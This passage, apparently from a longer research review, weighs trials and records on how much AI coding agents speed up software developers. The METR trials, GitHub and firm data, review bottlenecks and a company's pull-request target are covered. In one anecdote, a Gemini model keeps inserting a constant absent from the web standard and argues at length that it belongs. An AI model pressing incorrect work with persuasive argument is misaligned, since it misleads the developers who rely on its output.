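Cui and colleagues also found no clear gain among Microsoft's longer-serving developers, so this result conflicts less with their overall 26% gain than it seems to. The two trials also measured different outcomes and used different tools. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, with a typical study using about five. They concluded that AI can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

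METR measured the 19% slowdown among developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well. It didn't claim that AI slowed down most developers even then, and its later data suggest a speed-up.

### Why the tasks took longer

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in a sample of screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they spent a good part of their checking time on code they discarded.

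Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it when it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task. The projects were large and complex, and the AI was unreliable. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay because older software needed it. The evidence is tentative, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves little data in each.

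Domenic Denicola, a participant who maintains a browser engine called jsdom, has described doing 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine with AI and ten without. Denicola found the agent surprisingly bad at matching the project's style. When it wrote tests, it left out links to the relevant bug reports and added needless comments, despite many examples in nearby folders. A Gemini model kept adding a constant that wasn't in the web standard, and generated long arguments that it belonged there. After enough careful prompting, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again.

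Two of Denicola's AI tasks, estimated at 30 minutes and one hour, each took more than four hours. Together they account for over a quarter of Denicola's recorded time. Denicola also misjudged tasks without AI, overestimating some and underestimating others. Denicola thinks one developer's unlucky results are a worse guide than the average over all 246 tasks, whose confidence interval already allows for this kind of luck.

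Critics often object that the participants didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before the study, and Denicola had little experience with agents. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. Denicola also doubts that inexperience mattered much, since the agent was easy to learn, but Kwa attributes part of the result to it. Thirty hours may be enough to learn how to operate the tool but not which tasks to give it, so I would not rule out inexperience from the trial's data alone.

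Developers may also have done more on the tasks where they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on those tasks, though that could be chance (p = 0.16). If extra work explained the slowdown, developers who said AI had led them to do more should have slowed down most, but they slowed down less than the others.

The trial couldn't show what happens when a developer runs many agents at once. Denicola mostly watched one agent work on one task, and asynchronous agents such as Codex weren't available yet. Denicola would now write detailed descriptions of all nine AI tasks and run them in parallel. If one agent got stuck for half an hour, it would matter much less, because the developer would be reviewing another's code.

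### Why AI can feel faster than it is

Denicola found some repetitive tasks more fun with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. He didn't think this made the work faster. Other participants said that working with AI took less effort. Someone who feels less tired after a task may conclude that it took less time, which would fit the lighter workloads that developers reported to Wu and colleagues. The trial didn't measure effort, so this is only a possible explanation.

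Developers' estimates have risen a lot since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower answers when asked how much more valuable AI made their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or too cautious. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

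The 2025 trial doesn't show how to correct these newer answers. Its participants overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, but subtracting 40 points from a threefold speed-up would hardly change it. The size of the error may also have changed as the tools improved. Measuring it again would require another trial comparing participants' estimates with their measured times, and METR had already had difficulty with such a trial.

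### A trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of the new projects were smaller and less mature. The developers again listed their tasks before learning which ones they could use AI for. This time METR paid them $50 an hour.

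| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero change. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns that people have been quoting the 18% as METR's new finding, even though METR considers the data unreliable.

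The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it.

Another participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours with AI. Eight would also take two hours each by hand, and the other two would take 20 hours each. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial will show no benefit, even though AI would cut the total time for all ten from 56 hours to 20.

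The other problems don't all push the estimate the same way:

| Problem | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect the most from AI stay away | Understates the time saved |
| Developers hold back tasks they don't want to do by hand | Understates the time saved |
| Lower pay makes both of these more common | Understates the time saved |
| Developers abandon some tasks after learning they can't use AI | Probably understates it, if they abandon the slowest ones |
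| Developers work on something else while an agent runs | Unclear: counting the wait as work understates the saving, while forgetting time spent checking overstates it |
| Developers choose different kinds of task because they have agents | Time saved may overstate the added value |
| The finished work differs in quality, tests or documentation | Unclear, because time alone doesn't capture the difference |

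METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers. Partly because of what participants said in conversation, it also thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The change among returning developers, from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up, may not be a direct measure of progress, because only ten of the original 16 came back and their tasks had probably changed too. Cunningham (2025) had already pointed out that trials become hard to compare over time once AI affects which tasks people choose.

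The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to see how much the effect varied. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which gives some support to METR's concern that they would hold back those tasks.

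The difference between 12% and 5% is less certain than it looks, because TFD tried several cut-offs, favoured one that produced a large difference, and gave no uncertainty intervals. TFD also made a rough correction by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the overall speed-up to 20%. If the missing tasks were more like the one that takes two hours instead of 20, the correction would be far too small.

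### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Researchers can instead study what developers do with agents and estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand, which does not require anyone to give up AI. Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, tried this on 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. She divided the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with AI.

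Deng measured the time with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute periods and counting those in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. For the time without AI, one language model summarised the long transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful results. The second model had instructions to ignore failed and abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

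If a developer types messages in four of these periods while an agent builds the date filter, the time with AI is 40 minutes. If the model estimates that building the filter by hand would take three hours, the ratio is 4.5. If a second agent completes another task in the same four periods that would have taken two hours by hand, the ratio rises to 7.5.

The seven people's ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio ran, on average, more than two main agents at once, while the others mostly ran one. Deng thinks METR's trials may have understated what AI can do by having people work on one task at a time.

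Deng treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, partly because people use agents where they expect them to help, so the transcripts leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day, and no faster in the meetings that fill the other half, gets only 2.5 times as much done. The transcripts also include work that people wouldn't otherwise have done. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated manual time in a small sample.

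When Deng compared the model's estimates with people's own on 34 examples, the model's were usually higher and typically off by a factor of two or three. Staff are also quicker at their own specialities than the generic engineer assumed in the model's estimates. The method may miss some supervision, because half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing adds no time to the count. Careful reviewers could therefore appear to save more time than they do.

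Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method on OpenAI's public code for Codex. It had three models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken by hand. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of the days on which someone contributed code in the second quarter of 2026 came to more than 24 hours of estimated manual work, up from about 1% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI had only the finished changes, so it couldn't calculate how long people spent on them. On a typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The rise is still hard to explain unless agents became much more useful, but these hours, like Deng's ratios, are only an upper limit on the gain.

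### Comparing two agents instead

METR has since piloted a trial in which everyone gets AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which all participants worked on the same task, speeding up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

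This design avoids much of what went wrong in 2025. Participants don't have to work without AI and can't hold back tasks, and time spent waiting for an agent doesn't affect the result because the pilot counts only active human time. But the pilot can't show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than without AI, and it covers a single task whose result anyone can check with a timer. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) objects more broadly that trials with assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more done in their actual work.

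METR could combine the two designs by letting developers bring their own tasks and randomly giving them either a current agent or last year's. More developers would probably agree to this than to working without an agent, although some might still withhold tasks that only the newest agent can do.

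## Activity records from thousands of developers and hundreds of firms

Software projects already keep records that researchers can use to study developers' everyday work without asking anyone to give up their agents. These records cover far more people than any trial, and they include what happens after the pull request, up to releases or finished features. But the developers or their employers chose when to start using AI, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

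### Matching developers with others from a year earlier

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who started using autocomplete in 2022 or agents in 2025. They combined public activity with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot. For other companies' tools, they looked for traces in public projects. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they dated each developer's adoption of the agent to the first time the developer saved a change to such a file.

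The researchers used a form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group after it adopts something with the change in a group that hasn't. The comparison group comes from a year earlier. Someone who started using an agent on 10 September 2025 might be matched with a developer who opened a pull request on 10 September 2024, had been about as active in the 12 weeks before that, and never adopted the tool.

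A comparison within the same year would have been simpler but less reliable. Many developers with no public trace of AI probably used it in private, which would hide part of its effect. Those who did avoid it in late 2025 may have been less active in general, which would exaggerate the effect.

### From lines of code to releases

The table shows how much output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

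| Stage | Autocomplete alone | Synchronous agents alone | Asynchronous agents alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times the old level |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
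| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

The last column is the sum of the separate effects. For commits, gains of 36%, 109% and 34% add up to about 180%, or 2.8 times the old level. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the rest from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody observed a single group of developers reaching 17.3 times their old number of lines. If the agents' gains came on top of autocomplete's, multiplying the two would be more accurate than adding them. Commits would then be about 3.3 times the old level, but releases would still be about 1.3 times.

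Press reports sometimes mix figures from the last column with those for synchronous agents. 虎嗅网's *MIT与沃顿研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 20% rise in releases in its headline and a 180% rise in commits in its first point. The 20% figure is for synchronous agents alone, where commits rose 109%. The 180% rise in commits came with a 30% rise in releases.

Most of the gain in commits and pull requests does not reach releases. For synchronous agents, the share that did, which economists call "pass-through", was about 19% for commits and 31% for pull requests. It would be below 3% for lines of code, but they make a poor starting point because agents tend to write longer code than people do.

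Smaller commits don't seem to explain the pattern, since the average number of lines per commit didn't fall after adoption. The sample may explain some of it. The researchers compared each developer's output with that developer's own earlier average, so they could only include people who had already published a release. That left 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users whose commits they studied. The sample therefore excludes anyone who published their first release with an agent's help, and people who already released software regularly may gain less from agents at every stage. But Demirer and colleagues found the same decline from stage to stage when they analysed more and less active developers separately.

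Nearly all the measured gain in releases came from people who adopted Claude Code, whose releases rose by 29%. Releases rose by about 1% among users of GitHub's synchronous agent and hardly at all among Codex users, although both estimates are imprecise. Claude Code may have been the better tool at the time, and it runs mainly from the command line, which may have attracted more expert developers.

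### Whose output rose most

The percentages are averages across developers, so someone who makes one commit a week counts as much as someone who makes a hundred. If the first developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and the second from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more commits.

This affects the results a great deal because the least active developers gained most. Synchronous agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Adding up the effects of all three tools for the most active quarter gives 1.9 times as many commits instead of 2.8. A company whose developers already write code all day should probably expect a result closer to the lower figure.

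The gains also grew as the models improved. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Copilot's autocomplete used the same model throughout the period studied, and its early users showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than users' practice. Their records end in March 2026, so they don't cover the much stronger agents released since.

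### Checking for busy spells

A developer starting an ambitious project may adopt a new tool because they suddenly have a lot to do. Their output would then rise after adoption even if the tool were useless.

To see how large this effect might be, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with GitHub Pro and Docker, two products that don't use AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, so it works the same way on any computer. If people adopt tools during busy spells, their commits should also rise after they adopt these products.

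In the week after adoption, commits rose by 137% for GitHub Pro and 413% for Docker, but most of this increase vanished within about five weeks. Over the longer term, the researchers found no effect from GitHub Pro and a rise of about 23% from Docker, compared with 109% from synchronous agents. Because Docker may also make developers more productive, the researchers treat its 23% as an upper limit on how much busy spells could inflate their results. Subtracting the full 23 points from 109% would still leave a gain of 86%.

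This is good evidence that agents caused much of the increase in commits. It would be less convincing if people who adopt agents start larger projects than people who adopt Docker, and the test can't rule that out.

The researchers also point out that their autocomplete result agrees with the trials by Cui and colleagues, in which randomly assigned access to Copilot raised pull requests by 26%. The agreement is loose, because the 36% rise on GitHub is in commits, while pull requests rose by 11%. That is still within the trials' wide interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

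### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues used data on autocomplete alone to estimate how easily extra code can replace human effort (the elasticity of 0.25). Autocomplete only helps people write code, so any gain at a later stage should come from having more of it.

They started with the 228% rise in lines and applied their production formula five times, once for each later stage. They assumed that the formula's two unknowns, the elasticity and the weight given to the previous stage's output, were the same at every stage. An elasticity of about 0.25 and a weight of about 75% fit the measured results best.

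| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain calculated with these values |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

With the same values, even an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, they must do more than supply code. They may also help developers describe changes and find what needs checking.

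The estimate is rough because the model fits two unknowns to only five results, which leaves little room to test it, and the formula omits any time that developers move from typing to reviewing. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and the result only suggestive. The estimate also reflects how people worked with a tool from 2022, so it is weak evidence about how much human effort today's agents still need.

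### More apps but no more use

Because a release can still go unused, Demirer and colleagues looked at new apps in Apple's App Store and Google Play and new browser extensions in the Chrome Web Store.

| Store | New apps a month before agents spread | New apps a month by spring or mid-2026 | Share of new apps with very few users, from early to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 | About 100,000 | Rose from 79% to 86% |
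| Google Play | About 42,000, after years of decline | About 60,000 | Rose by a smaller amount |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023 | About 13,000 | Rose from 18% to 31% |

An app counted as having "very few users" if, in its first three months, it got fewer than 10 ratings in Apple's store, about 100 downloads or fewer in Google's, or fewer than 10 downloads in Chrome's. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no comparable rise in new programs.

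The total use of each month's new apps didn't grow with their number. For Apple and Google, ratings and downloads in the first three months were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. Chrome downloads fell, but they were already falling before agents arrived.

Demirer and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The extra apps may be worse, because agents make it easy to publish something that nobody has properly tested or improved. Or the apps may be just as good, but people have limited time and search rankings can only show so many of them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. More apps could also have appeared because people wanted new AI products, whether or not agents made them easier to write.

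The researchers also argue that the growing share of apps with hardly any users rules out another benefit, that people switch to new apps that suit them better without using more apps overall. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of apps that find some users can rise while their share falls. Suppose monthly launches doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 and the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number of such apps would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200, and people could be spending the same total time on a wider choice of apps.

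### Firms that adopted agents at different times

Most commercial software never appears in a public project or an app store. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) studied it with data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. Jellyfish combines data on its customers' code changes, task lists, calendars, staff records and use of AI tools, so the researchers could follow work from the first line of code to the finished feature.

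They also used difference-in-differences, but compared firms instead of individual developers. If one firm adopted agents in March and a similar one in October, the second firm shows roughly how the first would have developed between those months without agents. This works if the adoption date has little to do with how fast a firm was already growing. Chen and Stratton argue that the date often depends on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots take. That seems plausible for a delay of a few months, but firms that never adopt agents may differ in other ways.

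They measured finished work by counting the issues and "epics" resolved in Jira, a program many companies use to keep task lists. An issue counts as resolved once the code is running in the live system, and an epic is a whole project or feature. The date filter would be one issue, and a redesign of all the finance team's reports might be an epic. Splitting the filter into several pull requests wouldn't raise the number of resolved issues.

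In the 4 August 2026 version, agents raised commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, but the rise in resolved issues and epics was small and could have been chance. The researchers ruled out a rise in output of more than 12%. Older AI assistants raised commits by 9%, and their effects on lines of code and pull requests weren't clearly different from zero.

Larger issues, each involving more work, are unlikely to be hiding a real gain. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change after adoption. This evidence holds only if the issue descriptions reflect the amount of work.

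The firms' gains in code are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its developers don't use the agent. If half the developers in a firm use agents and produce 50% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by only 25%. The firm-level figure is therefore a worse measure of the tool itself, but it is more useful to a manager deciding whether to buy it.

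### What the November revision changes

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, from a software newsletter. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode from Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same number of firms and developers.

| | Version of 4 August | Revision of 14 November |
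|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Recorded work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code after adopting agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from opening a pull request to approval | Longer | +56.1% |

The August version of the study showed that agents produced more code without a detectable rise in finished work. The revision suggests that finished work probably rose too, but much less than code did. Resolved issues rose by an estimated 13.7%, about 38% of the rise in pull requests. That estimate is slightly above the largest rise compatible with the data in the August version.

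Better agents are an obvious explanation, since the revision adds five months in which the models improved a lot. But the revision also covers 63 fewer firms, and the researchers may have changed other parts of the analysis. The result is borderline and could shrink again with more data.

For synchronous agents on GitHub, 31% of the gain in pull requests carried through to releases. In Jellyfish's firms, a fairly similar 38% carried through to resolved issues. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because a release can contain dozens of resolved issues or just one. Still, two groups of researchers with different data and methods both found that well under half of the gain reached the later stage.

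In August, Chen and Stratton found no clear effect of agents on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the total number of employees. Their estimate for engineers was less precise, so a fall of up to 13.8% remained possible.

### From writing code to reviewing it

Code review explains much of the gap between pull requests and finished work. According to Woodruff, pull requests in the revised study waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer after a firm adopted agents, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. Chen and Stratton had found in August that a larger share of changes needed revisions, so reviewers had more changes to read and more of them to send back.

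Firms responded by moving people's time from coding to review. The revision estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. For example, a developer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 10 reviewing would now spend about 15.5 hours coding and 14.3 reviewing. The total would hardly change, but reviewing would take up almost half of it.

Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without proper checks, but took the new figures as evidence that this claim was wrong. The figures do show that firms put more effort into review, but review labour rose by almost the same percentage as lines of code, so reviewers seem to have spent about as much time on each line as before. Changes probably spent much of the longer delay waiting for a reviewer or for the author to reply.

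The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which is reassuring because the firms were producing more code and finishing somewhat more work. But Woodruff notes that the study has no data on failures in live systems, and that companies that pay to track their engineering work may be more disciplined than most. Bug reports also leave out faults that nobody noticed or wrote down.

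Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Most of the firms (79.1%) had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments.

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. If review keeps improving only at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or roughly 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or roughly 35% a year, to about 4.4 times its present level.

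Output levels off in the slower case because extra code eventually does little except lengthen the queue. The simulations are useful for comparing the two cases but aren't forecasts, because they extend a pattern from the first years of coding agents far into the future. A new kind of automated testing, for example, could alter how much review a code change needs. Woodruff warns that a company could also get faster approvals just by checking less.

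### Heavy use in busy weeks

A single employer's records can show how output varies from week to week. For example, a company might find that its developers open far more pull requests in weeks when they use agents heavily.

Readers could easily mistake that pattern for an effect of the tools. Suppose a developer uses an agent for every pull request, but the agent doesn't make them any faster. They open five pull requests in a normal week and two in a week full of planning meetings, so they use the agent much more in the normal week. That week has two and a half times as many pull requests because the developer had more time to code.

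Comparing each developer with themselves over time removes lasting differences between people, such as experience, but not differences between weeks. Researchers could count the meeting-free hours or the tasks due each week, but they would still miss some reasons a week was busy. Randomly assigning access to a tool, as Cui and colleagues did in their trials, avoids this problem.

The gap between adopters and other developers has a similar cause. People who chose to use agents in 2025 may have had more work suited to agents, or more interest in learning to use them. Their gains could be real but larger than a reluctant colleague would get from the same tool.

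### Value that the records miss

If a developer adds the date filter to a company's private sales system, Demirer and colleagues' data won't include it. Chen and Stratton's data would count it as one resolved issue, the same as a corrected label on the same page. Their check on the predicted length of issues would detect a shift to smaller tasks, but not to less useful tasks of the same size. Neither study can show whether the filter helps the finance team close its accounts a day earlier.

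The records can understate the benefits of agents too. A developer might use an agent to write better tests or tidy up code that has caused trouble for years. This produces no new release and perhaps no resolved issue, but it could make later features easier to build. Some of the extra code also goes into experiments that a team rightly abandons, and learning early that an idea doesn't work can be very useful.

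Other benefits may take longer to appear. Agents had been in wide use for about a year when Demirer and colleagues' data ended, and a new app often needs several rounds of changes before it attracts users. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the following decade, after companies had reorganised their work around computers. Software firms may likewise need to change how they plan and review work.

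That possibility doesn't justify counting the benefits in advance. Researchers could test it by following the firms that adopted agents earliest for another two or three years. If those firms' resolved issues and sales start to catch up with their pull requests, the low pass-through so far was partly a delay. Researchers should track sales as well as resolved issues because a firm can resolve more issues without making anything its customers want.

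## One company's target of doubling pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal: use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 and since revised, describes what happened next.

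The company reached its target in the tenth month. But a count can stop measuring what it used to once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), so much of the study tests whether the extra pull requests were real work. It also examines what happened to code review as the number of pull requests grew.

The company, which the paper doesn't name, sells software to other businesses, has several hundred engineers and ships its own AI features. It let developers use commercial AI tools with no limit on seats or spending, and its code includes many new projects. For these reasons, He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for other companies. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and none of its employees is an author, so the study is more independent than the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

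The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over the 28 months from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers used logs from Cursor and Claude Code, rather than developers' own reports, to identify who used each tool each month. In that time, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

### Each developer as their own control

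Even before they used AI, early adopters opened far more pull requests than their coworkers. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same.

Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests in September, starts using Claude Code in October and opens 40 the following April. Colleagues whose AI use didn't change go from 20 to 27 over the same period. The developer's output has doubled, but it would probably have reached 27 anyway, so the tool's estimated effect is a factor of 40/27, or about 1.5.

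The method assumes that without AI, the developer's output would have changed in the same way as those colleagues' output. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports this assumption. But a developer who took the target seriously might have started using Claude Code, working evenings and splitting pull requests in the same month, and flat output beforehand wouldn't rule that out.

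The main analysis covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. According to the usage logs, 451 of them adopted AI and 113 never did. However, 36 of those 113, about a third, opened at least one pull request with the company's AI label, so they had apparently used AI. When the researchers also used the labels to date adoption, their simplest estimate of the average gain rose from 42% to 51%.

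### From 2.09 times to 1.46

The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in January–April 2025 and 2.09 times as many, 44.3, in April 2026. Hiring faster developers can't explain this, because the output of the 246 people who were active throughout the study rose 2.3-fold. The measure in the email, which counts only merged pull requests and includes months when an engineer produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

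The estimates of how much of this came from AI are lower, and they vary a lot with the method.

| Estimate | Output as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|
| Raw average, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Nine months after a developer's own adoption | 1.99 |
| At April 2026 levels of use, allowing for one shift after the target | 1.72 |
| At April 2026 levels of use, allowing for every month's company-wide changes (the main estimate) | 1.46 |
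| Average after adoption, allowing for every month's company-wide changes | 1.22 |
| Average after adoption, Callaway–Sant'Anna method | 1.18 (could be chance) |
| Average after adoption, Borusyak method | 1.14 (borderline) |

The raw figure of 2.09 includes everything that changed at the company. The main estimate of 1.46 excludes anything that raised everyone's output in the same month, such as a holiday ending or managers talking about the target more often. This method attributes the difference, a further rise of about 43% on top of 1.46, to those shared monthly changes.

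Some of that 43% could still be due to AI. The adjustment removes company-wide rises in output to exclude the effect of pressure from the target. It would also have removed gains from AI if shared instructions for agents improved or if supposed non-users were using AI.

The last two rows use the Callaway–Sant'Anna and Borusyak methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet. The simpler models can also compare later adopters with earlier ones, which makes the later adopters look worse if the earlier ones are still improving. By early 2026, most of the company's developers had adopted, so few people remained for comparison, and some of those were using AI without appearing in the logs. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The two estimates also average over short and long periods of use, so they aren't directly comparable to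 the 1.46, which describes output at the end.

Taken together, the estimates leave little doubt that AI led developers to open more pull requests, but the increase due to AI could be well below 50%. The company achieved the doubling with a combination of AI, a public target and a year of other changes.

### Practice or better models

The main estimate is that a developer's output jumped by about 12% when they adopted AI, then grew further as they used it more. By April 2026 this further growth had added roughly another 31%, for a combined increase of about 46% (1.12 × 1.31).

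He and colleagues measured use as the total number of AI-written lines a developer had accumulated by the previous month. They treat the link between that total and output as an association, because higher output could also raise the total, as developers who open more pull requests accumulate more AI-written lines. Using the previous month's total removes some of this circularity, but a developer on a long productive run would still have both high use and high output.

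The models also improved while developers were gaining experience. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked for jumps in output after three model releases and, as a check on the method, after a fake release in August 2025, when nothing came out. The method failed the check, because the effect they found for the fake release was about as large as those for the real ones. The results for the real releases were also inconsistent, with drops after two and an implausible 85% jump after the third. Demirer and colleagues concluded from GitHub records that better models mattered more than practice, but this company's data can't confirm or contradict that.

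If the gain came from practice, developers at a company starting now may also need nine months to double their output. They could get much of the gain in the first week if it came from better models.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) provides the closest comparison. The study followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and compared each one's weeks with and without GitHub Copilot. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heavy use than in weeks of no use. The researchers compared weeks with similar amounts of time in code editors and browsers, so a week full of meetings can't account for the gap.

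They also checked whether engineers simply use more AI in productive weeks. Using Copilot in Word or Teams was almost unrelated to pull requests, and teammates' output rose only 1–2% in an engineer's heavy weeks. These are good tests, though an engineer might still turn to Copilot mainly in weeks when the work suits it. All three authors work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

At Microsoft, the gain levelled off at 39% for moderate use and 41% for heavy use, while in He and colleagues' study the gap between the heaviest users and the rest kept widening. The two results needn't conflict, because one concerns weekly use of the tool and the other total use. He and colleagues also sorted people into heavy and light users by what they did after adopting the tool, so the heavy group may have contained the developers who were already the most productive.

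### Four checks for gaming

He and colleagues ran four checks for split pull requests and other ways of reaching the target without doing more work.

The researchers first checked whether output rose for everyone soon after the email, as it should have if people were responding to it. Output across the company rose by only about 10% at that point, and most of the increase came after each developer adopted the tool. This makes an immediate reaction unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a delayed one, because the company had set a twelve-month deadline and pressure may have built up as June 2026 approached.

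Splitting work into more pull requests would also have made each one smaller, but they grew. The median rose from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. However, AI tends to write longer code. The middle value in the METR trial that Kwa cites is 1.8 times as many lines for the same job. At that ratio, 61 lines would correspond to about 34 from a person, so the typical pull request may contain about as much work as before, which still counts against widespread splitting.

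For the third check, the researchers sorted pull requests by their titles, including any labels in them, and by their branch names. Padding would probably fall under maintenance, the category for tests, documentation and routine updates.

| Type of pull request | Monthly average per developer before the target | Estimated multiple at April 2026 levels of use |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 5.8 | 2.1 |
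| Bug fixes | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Maintenance | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Could not be classified | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| All types | 21.2 | 1.8 |

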